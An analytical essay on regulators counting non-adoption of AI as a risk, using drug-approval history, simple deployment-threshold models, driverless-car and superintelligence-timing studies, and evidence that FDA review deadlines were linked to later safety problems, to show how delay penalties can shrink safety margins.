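# When regulators count not deploying AI as a hazard: what happens to safety margins

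## What it means to treat not using AI as a risk

Safety regulation for a new technology normally concerns what could go wrong when people use it. In the last few years, some authorities in finance, defence and health have also begun to treat not using artificial intelligence (AI), or adopting it late, as a risk. The Reserve Bank of India's *FREE-AI Committee Report* (2025), for example, lists "AI inertia" as a risk alongside faulty models and cyberattacks. A *non-deployment hazard* is the harm, or claimed harm, from not using an AI system or using it late, when an authority lists it among the risks that organisations must manage.

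Treating not using AI as a risk makes some sense. A bank that screens payments with fixed rules will miss some money launderers whom a better system would catch, and the harm to the people they defraud is as real as the harm to customers whom a faulty AI system locks out of their accounts. But a manager who expects blame only for a bad deployment has good reason to keep testing, and adding blame for lateness gives that manager a reason to stop sooner. Stopping sooner may be an improvement if the testing had gone on too long, but it may also let through a fault that another month of trials would have exposed.

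### Two ways of being wrong

A regulator can err by allowing something harmful or by keeping out something useful. Most of the thinking about these errors comes from drug regulation. Researchers often call them type I and type II errors, but they don't number them consistently. In *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of research on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), type I means approving a drug that is ineffective or unsafe, and type II means rejecting a good one. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015) reverse the numbers in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*. The terms "wrongful approval" and "wrongful refusal" avoid this confusion. Delay is a temporary form of wrongful refusal.

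Wrongful refusals are much harder to see than wrongful approvals. When a drug kills someone, there is an identifiable patient, a prescription and often a lawsuit. But patients who die for lack of a good drug die of the disease they already had, and nobody can tell which of them it would have saved. The economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser argue that the FDA puts far too much weight on wrongful approvals for this kind of reason, and that its wish to avoid blame makes the bias worse.

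They set out the trade-off in a small model. Suppose a drug raises a patient's chance of survival by *i* through its healing effect and lowers it by *r* through its side effects. A patient who cares only about staying alive takes the drug whenever *i* is larger than *r*. But suppose the patient, or the regulator, regards a death from the drug as *w* times as bad as a death from the disease. Then the drug is acceptable only if

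*i* > *w* × *r*, which is the same as *r* < *i* / *w*.

When *w* is 1.5, a drug with a 15 percent chance of saving the patient is acceptable only if its chance of killing the patient is at most 10 percent. If *w* is 3, that maximum falls to 5 percent. A regulator using the higher weight would refuse a drug that saved fifteen patients in a hundred and killed six, even though approving it would save a net nine lives.

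Viscusi and Zeckhauser favour a *w* of 1. That is a moral position, and many people hold that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. The model doesn't settle that dispute, but it does quantify the consequences of each answer.

### The drug lag

The longest public argument about wrongful refusal began after 1962, when the US Congress responded to the thalidomide disaster by requiring manufacturers to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. In the early 1970s the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the change had cut the yearly flow of new drugs by about 60 percent and delayed others by two years or more. The Heritage Foundation's *The Drug Regulation Act* cited these figures while Congress was considering another drug bill. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, an opinion piece that restates the case against delay, says that Peltzman also found no measurable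 gain in safety, and that in 1974 another researcher, Wardell, documented what he called the "drug lag" between the United States and other developed countries. Peltzman's 60 percent figure is limited evidence because it depends on an estimate of how many new drugs there would have been without the 1962 law, which nobody could observe.

The General Accounting Office, which audits for Congress, had firmer numbers. Its *FDA Drug Approval* (1980) followed the 132 applications that companies filed in 1975. By the end of May 1979 the FDA had approved 69 of them, after an average of 20 months, and only one within the six months envisaged by law. That average understates the delay because it leaves out applications still waiting at that date. The Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies* gives a figure of 34 months. The GAO also checked when 14 important drugs became available abroad,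 and found that 13 had reached at least one other country before the United States. Propranolol, a major advance against high blood pressure, was on sale in Britain more than seven years before Americans could get it.

FDA officials told the auditors that reviewers had learned to be cautious after congressional hearings in the late 1960s and early 1970s attacked the agency over particular drugs. By the time of the audit, the mood in Congress had shifted towards approving more drugs, but the officials thought that scrutiny from either side lengthened reviews because reviewers responded by documenting more. They did recall one case in which patients who lacked a drug had made their need known. The Epilepsy Foundation of America persuaded the FDA to compel a manufacturer to apply for approval of sodium valproate, an epilepsy drug that Swiss patients had had for years.

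Much of the delay had nothing to do with caution. The GAO found vague guidelines, uneven workloads, slow feedback to companies, and companies that submitted incomplete applications and were slow to fix them. This seems to be the episode's most useful lesson for AI. Clearing a queue takes no protection away from patients, while cutting a trial short may take away a good deal, and a count of months saved doesn't distinguish between the two.

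The lag shrank after a 1992 law let the FDA charge companies fees, which paid for more reviewing capacity, and set goals for review times. Viscusi and Zeckhauser report that the median approval time for standard drugs fell from 22 months in 1993 to about 12 in 2003, and for priority drugs from 14 months to about 6. The share of new American drugs approved in the United States before any other country rose from 28 percent before the law to 50 percent after a further reform in 1997. The formal standards of safety and efficacy did not change, though critics worried that hurried reviewers would apply them less well. That worry persists, and the Associated Press has reported alarm among FDA staff over a voucher programme that promises approval of some medicines in as little as one month.

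The right amount of caution also depends on the disease. The usual statistical standard allows a 2.5 percent chance of approving a drug that does not work. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* cites a calculation that weighs this risk against the risk of rejecting a drug that works. It would allow between 23.9 and 27.8 percent. The same reasoning would favour a much tighter limit for a mild condition that already has decent treatments.

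The parallel between the FDA and organisations that use AI is imperfect, because some of those organisations gain from deploying it sooner. The *real cost of delay* is the benefit that patients, customers or soldiers lose while a sound system is not in use, whether or not anyone is penalised for it. The FDA bore none of that loss and had little to gain from approving a good drug early. A bank that installs a good fraud model keeps part of the savings, and competition gives it another reason to move quickly. The argument that someone must counterbalance an organisation's timidity is therefore weaker for the bank than it was for the FDA. The argument regains its strength where outsiders bear the loss, as they largely do with money laundering.

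### Precaution, and precaution in reverse

Lawyers had the same dispute in more general terms. The precautionary principle, which appears in many environmental treaties, says roughly that it is better to be safe than sorry. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, accepts its weak form, that a lack of certainty about a danger is no excuse for refusing affordable protection against it. The strong form requires regulation whenever harm is possible, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Sunstein objects that this gives no guidance. Every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk to health or the environment, so a principle that forbids risky steps forbids all of them. He argues that people believe they can follow it because they notice only some of the risks. They feel a loss more keenly than a gain they never had, and they fear the hazards that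 come easily to mind.

*Risk versus Risk* (Graham and Wiener, 1995) collects cases in which protecting against one danger created another. For example, air-pollution controls left hazardous solid waste behind, and bans on chemicals led manufacturers to use more dangerous substitutes. Graham and Wiener proposed comparing the risk a measure reduces with the risks it adds, and looking for the option that does best overall.

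All this supports listing non-deployment as a risk, but not ranking it first. An authority that demanded adoption whenever delay might do harm, however thin the evidence, would be applying the strong precautionary principle in reverse. Sunstein's objection would still apply, because deployment is risky too. He speaks well of European Commission guidance that has officials examine the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting. A regulator who counts the harm of going without AI has done only part of that comparison.

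Risk comparison has critics. *What's the Risk in Risk?*, Esty's review of Graham and Wiener's book, describes environmental groups who thought that centring the US Environmental Protection Agency's work on risk analysis would inhibit regulation. The agency's head removed "risk" from its guiding principles, reportedly at the urging of the groups' leaders. Their concern was reasonable, and it also applies to AI. Anyone can claim that a safeguard does harm by causing delay, but finding out how much harm it does may take years.

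Viscusi and Zeckhauser offer an argument for early use. When the size of a risk is uncertain, trying an option yields information about it, and one can abandon it if the results are bad. Of two options with the same expected risk, the less well understood one is therefore the better choice over several periods. The argument is good, but it assumes that someone is watching for bad results and is free to act on them.

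### Where a safety margin can be seen

A *safety margin* is the gap between the protection that a use of AI has and the least it would need. Engineers who design a bridge can state theirs as a multiple of the expected load. Nobody can do this for a system that screens payments or reads scans, because the least protection it needs usually becomes known only when something fails. What an outsider can observe is what the margin consists of:

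- the evidence that an organisation requires before release, such as trials, independent validation or a comparison with the existing method;
- the checks during use, such as monitoring, human review of a sample of decisions and reports of incidents;
- the time and authority to stop, meaning that a named person can halt the system, has long enough to do so, and will not suffer for it.

An organisation that cuts protection in one place may have added it elsewhere, so the cut doesn't prove that the whole safety margin has shrunk. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, relates that American critics of the FDA in the drug-lag debate praised Britain for its more flexible approach to proof of efficacy and its greater reliance on surveillance after a drug went on sale. The GAO added that British regulators could confine a drug to hospitals or to certain specialists,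 which the FDA then had no power to do. Britain could therefore release drugs earlier and still control their use, but an authority that copied only the early release would have lacked those controls.

Safety margins can also be too wide. If a fifth round of validation finds nothing that the fourth missed, customers who waited for it gained nothing from the delay.

The *deployment threshold* is the highest probability of serious failure at which a decision-maker will still deploy. In the drug model above, it corresponds to the limit *i* / *w*, the largest chance of a fatal side effect that the regulator would accept. A *delay penalty* is any disadvantage that a rule or supervisor imposes on an organisation for adopting late or not at all. It gives a decision-maker who weighs the consequences of waiting against those of deploying a reason to accept a higher chance of failure. The penalty may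 not match the harm that the delay causes. For example, a regulator might fine a bank heavily for being late with a system that would have helped hardly anyone.

### From a remark to a fine

Official pressure to adopt AI comes in very different strengths, and public discussion tends to run them together. From weakest to strongest:

1. A statement that non-adoption is a risk. In the Treasury Department's *Treasury Launches the Artificial Intelligence (AI) Innovation Series*, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of recognising "failure to adopt productivity-enhancing technology as its own risk". No bank had to do anything as a result.
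2. A duty to study adoption and file a plan. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the territory's banks, told those with significant local operations, in *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Monitoring of Suspicious Activities* (2024), to send it a feasibility study and an implementation plan with board-level sign-off by the end of March 2025.
3. Leniency or credit for adopters. The Reserve Bank of India's committee recommended a more tolerant approach to compliance for low-risk AI.
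4. Speed targets and rankings tied to money. The US Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, wants the newest models in service within 30 days of public release, ranks projects by speed and impact, and will base future funding mainly on usage and effect on missions. A count of use or speed by which somebody judges an organisation is an *adoption metric*.
5. Fines, payment cuts or liability. The United States did this with an earlier technology, when it reduced Medicare payments to hospitals and doctors who failed to make the required use of electronic health records. Liability would work through the courts, if judges came to treat a doctor's failure to use an AI tool as negligence.

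Much of what people call a penalty for not using AI belongs near the top of this list, among the weakest forms. The Hong Kong letter specifies no sanction for a bank that studies the matter and decides against using AI, and the Indian text is a committee's advice. Still, the pressure can be stronger than the wording suggests. A board that has signed a plan for its supervisor will not readily abandon it, and now that banks have filed their plans, the HKMA (2026) has told them to keep the plans under review and report progress when asked. Similarly, a programme manager may respond more to an adoption metric that influences the budget than to a fine that nobody expects to pay.

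Any of these rules could correct excessive caution or remove protection that was needed. The two can look identical on the day of release, since in both cases a system goes into use sooner and with less testing. If the caution was excessive, the benefits arrive earlier and serious failures do not become more common, but if the protection was needed, failures later rise, or faults emerge in use that the abandoned tests would have caught. Telling the two cases apart requires a record of failures as well as adoption, and adoption is much easier to count.

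## How a penalty for delay moves the deployment threshold

Suppose an organisation is deciding whether to put an AI system into use. If the system is sound, using it brings a benefit *B*. If it has a serious fault, using it does harm *H*, and the organisation puts the chance of such a fault at *p*. On average, deploying is then worth

(1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *H*.

Staying with the existing method is worth zero, because nothing changes, so deploying makes sense whenever this sum is positive. Now suppose an authority imposes a delay penalty *D* on organisations that do not deploy. Staying put is then worth −*D*, and deploying is the better choice whenever the sum above is larger than −*D*. Rearranging gives

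*p* < (*B* + *D*) / (*B* + *H*).

The right-hand side is the deployment threshold.

Suppose a failure does nineteen times as much harm as a success does good, so that *B* = 1 and *H* = 19. With no penalty for delay, the threshold is 1/20, or 5 percent. A penalty of 1 raises it to 2/20, or 10 percent. A penalty of 19 raises it to 20/20, or 100 percent. Delay is then as bad for the organisation as a failure, so it does best to deploy anything that has some chance of working.

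The formula already includes the benefit that users lose while they wait, because an organisation that holds back goes without *B*. A penalty of 1, which equals that benefit, counts the same loss twice and doubles the threshold. An authority can easily make this mistake when it adds non-deployment to a list of risks. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models when to release an AI system's weights (the trained numbers that let anyone run it). The model has one set of terms for the benefits before and after release, and a separate penalty that grows with each year of waiting. Such a penalty is legitimate only if it represents something other than the missing benefits.

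The threshold also depends on what triggers the penalty. If the authority imposed it only when the system turned out to have been sound, the threshold would be (*B* + *D*) / (*B* + *D* + *H*). A penalty of 1 would then give 9.5 percent, much as before, but a penalty of 19 would give 51 percent, and no penalty could raise the threshold to 100 percent. This rule would be hard to apply because the authority can seldom find out whether a system was sound if nobody deploys it.

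### Correcting a bias and adding one

The calculation so far assumes that the organisation feels the whole benefit and the whole harm, but few real decision-makers do. A hospital safety committee, for example, might get the blame for any failure but credit for only half the benefit. Its *B* is then 0.5, and its threshold is 0.5/19.5, or about 2.6 percent. The committee will turn down systems with a 3 or 4 percent chance of failure, even though patients would be better off with them on balance. A delay penalty of 0.475 brings the threshold back to 0.975/19.5, or 5 percent, correcting the committee's excess caution as the penalty's supporters hope.

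A gatekeeper who counted every unit of harm double would also stop at 2.6 percent. This doubling is the extra weight *w* from the drug model, and people who think it is morally right to give harm extra weight will not want a penalty for delay to cancel it.

Now take a company that keeps the whole benefit but bears only half the harm, because its customers bear the rest. Without a penalty for delay, its threshold is 1/10.5, or about 9.5 percent. A penalty of 1 raises it to 2/10.5, or about 19 percent. The company would then deploy a system with a 15 percent chance of failure, although the average loss for everyone together would be 2, twice the benefit of a sound system.

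The correct penalty follows from the two shares. If the decision-maker feels a share *b* of the benefit and a share *h* of the harm, the penalty that restores the right threshold is

*D* = (*h* − *b*) × *B* × *H* / (*B* + *H*).

It is positive only when the decision-maker feels more of the harm than of the benefit. For the gatekeeper it comes to 0.475, and for the company it comes to −0.475, which means that the authority should charge the company for deploying or pay it to wait. An authority that applies one penalty to a whole sector will meet both kinds:

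| Decision-maker | No penalty | Penalty of 0.475 | Penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feels all the benefit and all the harm | 5% | 7.4% | 10% |
| Feels half the benefit and all the harm | 2.6% | 5% | 7.7% |
| Feels all the benefit and half the harm | 9.5% | 14% | 19% |

### What a penalty does to testing

Organisations can usually test a system before deciding whether to deploy it. Suppose *p* is 4 percent. Deploying without testing is then worth 0.96 × 1 − 0.04 × 19, or 0.20. Now suppose a test would reveal any fault, but the delay would reduce the benefit by a tenth. The system passes 96 percent of the time and yields 0.9. Otherwise, the organisation scraps it and loses nothing. Testing first is therefore worth 0.96 × 0.9, or 0.864.

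The difference between the two, 0.664, is the value of the test. If an authority sets the penalty for delay above that, skipping the test becomes the rational choice. Sound systems go into use with or without the penalty, because the 4 percent risk was already under the 5 percent threshold. Adoption figures would show only that systems were arriving sooner. But one in twenty-five of the systems reaching users would be faulty, and the test would have caught all of them.

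A smaller penalty is enough to rule out testing when the test is imperfect or the organisation bears only part of the harm. A test that catches four faults in five and takes as long as the perfect test is worth 0.712, so a penalty just above 0.512 makes it not worth running. For the company that bears half the harm, deploying untested is worth 0.58 and the perfect test adds only 0.284, so any penalty above 0.284 is enough. A deadline for reviewing drugs penalises a regulator's testing time in the same way.

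A penalty for delay can do good by stopping tests that aren't worth running. With these numbers and no penalty, the perfect test is worth its delay only if the chance of a fault is above about 0.5 percent. If earlier checks have reduced that chance to 0.3 percent, the delay from another round harms users more than the test helps them. To stop such tests without also stopping worthwhile ones, an authority has to know roughly how much risk remains when the organisation asks to stop testing.

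### Harm that can be undone

Some faults show up only in use, so no test before release will find them. The organisation can instead release the system to a few people and watch for faults. Suppose it serves 5 percent of its customers for the first tenth of the period, and any fault appears in that time. If the damage stays with those customers, a faulty system does harm of 0.95 instead of 19, and the plan is worth about 0.83, nearly as much as the perfect test. But if even a small release does the full harm, for instance by leaking data that nobody can recall, the plan is worth only about 0.11. That is less than releasing the system to everyone at once, because the limited release adds delay without reducing the harm.

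Monitored release suits harm that people can contain and reverse. When harm is irreversible, waiting has a value of its own, which economists call *option value*, because it keeps open the choice to deploy later, while a deployment may be impossible to undo.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, built this idea into a model of a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to cause a disaster, in which case some sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. As years pass without a disaster, society becomes more confident that none is coming. A sector should switch when

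yearly gain from switching > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × loss if stuck.

Here *μ* is the current estimate of the probability that a disaster is coming at all, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it is coming, and *η* is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The loss covers the damage and the output the old technology would have kept producing. If *η* were zero, the right-hand side would be zero and a sector should switch as soon as the new technology was even slightly better than the old one.

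In a numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial chance of a disaster at 20 percent, the average wait for it at 20 years and the chance of getting stuck at one half, with damage of one to five times a sector's output. Adoption across the whole economy should then take about 40 years if the new technology raises the growth rate by 0.6 percentage points, and almost 60 years if it raises it by 1.8 points. Faster progress slows adoption because the damage from misuse grows with the technology's abilities, and because a short delay in a fast-growing economy reduces the long-run total only slightly.

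These durations are illustrative, and the authors stress how uncertain the inputs are. The result about faster progress reverses when the damage is smaller than what the technology produces. The model also assumes that society learns about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. If society learns more by using it than by waiting, there is a case for early experiments in a few sectors. Faster adoption may be best if rules can prevent misuse.

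Acemoglu and Lensman's conclusions about incentives depend less on the exact numbers. Firms that bear only part of the damage adopt too early, and the most dangerous sectors may adopt first. The model's remedy is a tax on using the technology, equal to the expected damage the firm ignores. This tax is the negative penalty from the formula above, and a delay penalty on the same firms would lead them to adopt even earlier. Because such a tax requires detailed knowledge of each sector, Acemoglu and Lensman also consider letting low-harm sectors choose freely while barring high-harm sectors from using the technology until the risk has fallen.

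In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for learning both by using a technology and by waiting. They study a firm that gains more from success than society does, or suffers less from failure, and that may know more than its regulator. In this setting, the best guarantee against bad outcomes is a cap on how quickly the firm may scale up, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. A firm that scales up more slowly than the cap allows does society no harm on average, because going slowly keeps open the option of stopping. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that a scheme that penalises delay, by charging the firm less as it scales up towards the cap, is worse than one whose charges don't fall in this way. Their proof does not cover a gatekeeper who is too cautious, because it assumes throughout that the firm is more eager to deploy than society is.

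A firm may have its own reasons to wait even if its system could harm nobody else. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), a paper from a venture-capital firm, compares full deployment, a limited pilot and waiting when AI models are improving quickly. Full deployment ties the firm to today's models, and the installed system may capture only a fraction of later improvements. If we ignore what the firm learns from using the system, faster expected progress favours waiting whenever that fraction is smaller than the chance that adopting later will pay. A pilot costs something now, but the firm can abandon it and still use the skills it built. The model leaves out competition, which would often favour moving sooner. Still, an adoption metric that counts only systems in full use would record a sensible pilot as delay.

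### Driverless cars

The best-known estimate of the harm from waiting concerns driverless cars. For *The Enemy of Good*, a report by the research organisation RAND, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions about the cars, how fast people would buy them, and human drivers. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) presents the results. In every scenario, early release saved more lives than waiting in the long run, and in most it also saved more in the near term.

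In one scenario, self-driving cars that are 10 percent safer than the average human driver go on sale in the United States in 2020. They become about 90 percent safer by 2035, account for 80 percent of all miles driven after 40 years, and save an estimated 1.1 million lives by 2070. In a second scenario, regulators require the cars to be nearly perfect, so they don't go on sale until 2040. Adoption is faster, reaching 80 percent of miles in 30 years, but the cars save an estimated 580,000 lives by 2070, about 520,000 fewer than in the first scenario.

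Most of the difference in this pair seems to come from starting to replace human drivers twenty years sooner. Learning by driving, which is often the argument for early release, seems to explain less of it, because the early cars become nearly perfect only about five years before the late ones. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) also lists among the model's inputs whether cars already on the road can receive later improvements. If they cannot, the first buyers will drive the least safe version for as long as they keep it.

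The most serious objection comes from Kalra's own earlier work. The scenarios assume that the cars are 10 percent safer, which somebody would have to establish before release. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated that showing how reliably a driverless car avoids deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and sometimes hundreds of billions, which would have taken the test fleets of the time decades or centuries. A regulator who requires cars to be 10 percent safer may therefore unknowingly approve one that is 10 percent more dangerous. In terms of the threshold formula, RAND counted *B* carefully but said little about *p*, though it acknowledges that there was no accepted way to check whether a car had reached a given level of safety.

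Phil Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, doubts that mileage can show whether driverless cars are safe enough, even after release. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman (2025) points out that every software update may invalidate the previous version's record. He also objects to judging safety by total deaths alone, because it matters who dies. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he imagines that driverless cars cut annual road deaths in the United States from 40,000 to 10,000, but that every victim is a child on a marked crossing, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. Hardly anyone would accept that result, despite the lower total. He adds that cheap driverless travel could put more cars on the road and raise total deaths even if each mile became somewhat safer.

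Koopman would also allow imperfect cars onto the road, once they are no worse than human drivers overall and meet other conditions, such as not shifting risk onto pedestrians. Kalra, too, thought the cars should probably be deployed when they were somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect", because public anger over an early crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than waiting would. Her husband was co-founder and president of a company developing driverless vehicles when the report came out. RAND disclosed this and said that neither he nor his employers had influenced the work.

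RAND's result is good evidence against requiring self-driving cars to be nearly perfect before release, but much weaker evidence for releasing cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers, because no one can confirm such a small advantage in advance.

### Drug trials

Drug regulation has a more exact version of the argument. Regulators customarily limit the chance of approving a useless drug to 2.5 percent. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, asked what limit would minimise the expected harm to patients if wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals were each weighted by the harm they cause. They based the weights on a 2010 study of how much death and disability different diseases cause in the United States.

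*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* puts the best limit for pancreatic cancer at 27.9 percent. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, even a far stricter limit of 2.5 percent is too lenient. A penalty for delay that applied equally to both diseases would therefore be wrong for at least one of them.

The 27.9 percent is the chance that a useless drug passes. It is not a deployment threshold, which concerns the chance that a drug that has passed is useless. That chance also depends on the share of candidates that are useless. Suppose drugs that work pass 80 percent of the time. With a limit of 27.9 percent, about a quarter of approved drugs are useless if half of all candidates are, and about three quarters are useless if nine in ten candidates are.

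The strongest objection is that a looser limit would change what companies submit. Under the customary standard, a company with an ineffective drug has a 2.5 percent chance of success in one trial. At 27.9 percent, it could run three trials and have a better than 60 percent chance that at least one succeeded. Unless the regulator insisted on seeing all three, companies would have reason to submit many more ineffective drugs. The estimates of harm are also open to dispute. A figure for the burden of a disease measures death and disability across a population, but not how a particular patient would weigh a small hope of a cure against months of side effects, or how much harm an ineffective drug does by keeping patients from a better one.

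Regulators have moved partly in this direction. The FDA has issued draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine a trial's results with what researchers knew beforehand and can account for the harm from each kind of error. But *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a commentary, expresses disappointment that the first method the draft gives for setting a standard for success is still to calibrate it to the rate of wrongful approvals.

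### When to launch superintelligence

The largest claim about the harm of waiting concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost everything. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares launching it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and extend this to about 1,400, assuming everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching lengthens the average life as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent.

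The threshold formula gives the same figure. The benefit is 1,360 extra years and the harm is the loss of 40, so the threshold is 1,360/1,400, or about 97 percent. The threshold depends mostly on the size of the benefit. If superintelligence added only 20 years, it would be 20/60, or 33 percent.

A choice between now and never is unrealistic, and most of Bostrom's paper is about when to launch. Waiting lets researchers make the system safer, but about 170,000 people die each day in the meantime. In most of his cases, the best delay is no more than a few years. It is short when safety work is very fast, because the risk soon falls, and when safety work is very slow, because waiting achieves little. It is longest when safety work moves at an intermediate speed. Bostrom also expects safety work to go fastest just after a capable system exists, since researchers can then study the system itself.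 In many cases, he therefore advises developing the system quickly, then pausing for some months or a few years before releasing it fully.

When Bostrom adds safety tests to the model, the best plan is to launch soon if the AI keeps passing them and to wait longer if it keeps failing. He notes that such tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. A penalty that grew with every month of waiting would weaken that willingness most when the AI was failing the tests. Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could drive the work to less careful developers or, if it came too early, make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered.

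The analysis counts only people alive now. Anyone who also cares about future generations has to add their loss to *H*, and the threshold then falls steeply. If the harm were a thousand times the 1,360 years of benefit, the threshold would be 0.1 percent. Bostrom says in his introduction to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he left this perspective out for length and that an overall verdict would need it. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström still reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom also points out that interests differ among people alive today, because the old and the ill gain most from an early launch and the young and healthy lose less by waiting.

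In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a regulator that limits both danger and delay. A leading AI company must keep the monthly risk of catastrophe under a ceiling and reach each level of capability at most twelve months late, so that a rival does not overtake it. Whether the company can meet both limits depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. In Gan's main scenario, the final model without protection would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so the company must halve the danger almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if all the company's computing power goes into safety, so the whole task takes at least 17.2 months.

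The company has 30 months, made up of 18 for development at full speed and the 12 months of permitted delay. At the assumed productivity of safety research, that is enough time to meet both the ceiling and the deadline. The company could do only safety research at first, then follow the original development path using a smaller share of a computing supply that has grown in the meantime. If safety research is only just productive enough for this plan to work, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service. These percentages deserve little weight because the inputs are the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, but the conflict between the two limits does not depend on them. If safety research were half as productive as the scenario assumes, the halvings alone would take more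 than 34 months, and the regulator would have to give up either the ceiling or the deadline.

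## What earlier penalties for delay did to safety

Gan's regulator is hypothetical, but American health authorities have twice penalised delay on a large scale, through the 1992 law on drug-review fees and a 2009 law on electronic health records. Researchers have had years to measure what followed. Neither case involved AI. The drug law put time pressure on people who check a product before others use it, much as a bank's model validators do. The records law pressed organisations to install complicated software and make it work.

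### Drug reviewers against the clock

In return for the fees, the 1992 law, the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, committed the FDA to deadlines, which run from the date a company submits its application. The FDA has six months to decide on a "priority" drug, one that significantly improves on existing treatments or treats a disease with no satisfactory therapy. For other new drugs it originally had 12 months, and since 1997 it has had 10. The FDA aims to meet these deadlines for 90% of applications.

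No law requires the FDA to meet these deadlines, as KFF Health News points out in *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, but the agency could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees that paid for staff if it missed them. This fits the definition of a deadline in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), which is a target time combined with a penalty for missing it. Once a drug was late, it could no longer count towards the year's goal, so the agency had much less reason to hurry it.

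The FDA could meet a deadline by rejecting a drug or sending it back to the company for more work. A programme that tests an AI model and rejects it still hasn't met the Pentagon's 30-day target for putting new models into service. The Pentagon's target therefore creates more pressure to approve than the FDA's deadline.

Even so, the FDA's deadlines changed when approvals came. Carpenter and colleagues studied 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 and estimated how likely a drug still under review was to win approval in each month. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, they report that the approval rate rose about eightfold from the fourth month to the sixth, then fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth. There was no such peak before the law. The best evidence that the deadline caused the peak is that when the deadline for standard drugs moved from 12 months to 10 in 1997,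 their peak moved with it, although the fall after the new deadline was too small to rule out chance.

Bunching is harmless in itself, since a reviewer who finishes on the last day may have used every day well. But Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA officials challenged the result. The 2012 paper re-examined the question using more years of data.

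The study covers 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, and compares drugs approved in the last two months before their deadline with drugs approved at any other time. It adjusts for the disease, the year, the drug's priority status, the company's experience and the number of earlier drugs for the same condition. For drugs approved just before the deadline, the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons were 6.9 times as high, and the odds of a new "black-box" warning, for serious risks, were 3.3 times as high. These drugs also had more safety alerts.

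These figures are imprecise because withdrawals are rare. Based on the paper's standard errors, the 95 percent ranges are roughly 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals and 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings.

Carpenter and colleagues suggest that the damage came at the end of the review, when the FDA consults outside advisers and settles the wording of the label. Doctors use a drug's label to learn who should not take it and at what dose it becomes dangerous, so a rushed label can make an acceptable drug unsafe in use. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff complained of too little time for these steps. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were also less likely than earlier drugs to go before an advisory committee. It is less clear whether this was especially true of drugs approved just before the deadline, since the difference was significant in only one of two statistical models.

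The FDA's side did not accept the new analysis either. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli report several clear errors in the data and say the analysis left out obvious differences between drugs that could explain the result. After correcting for both, they found the link "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli had also criticized the 2008 paper, so the dispute was largely between the same people and needed an independent check.

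HealthDay's *Postmarket Safety Events for 32 Percent of Novel Therapeutics* describes a 2017 study in which Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed all 222 new drugs and biological medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median of 11.7 years, they counted 3 withdrawals, 61 new boxed warnings and 59 safety communications, affecting 32 percent of the products. Products approved near the deadline had 1.9 times as many of these events as others (95 percent range 1.19 to 3.05), according to the abstract in PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*. The sample overlaps with Carpenter's, so this isn't wholly new evidence, but a different team found an effect in the same direction.

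Downing's team also found that products reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many safety events as the rest, so speed itself was evidently not the problem. Perhaps reviewers finish straightforward drugs quickly. If so, the drugs still under review near the deadline are the difficult ones, and they might have had more trouble later however carefully they were reviewed. Carpenter and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing drugs with similar recorded features, but they acknowledge that unrecorded differences could remain. The deadlines probably did some harm to safety, but a doubling of later problems seems more plausible than a sevenfold increase.

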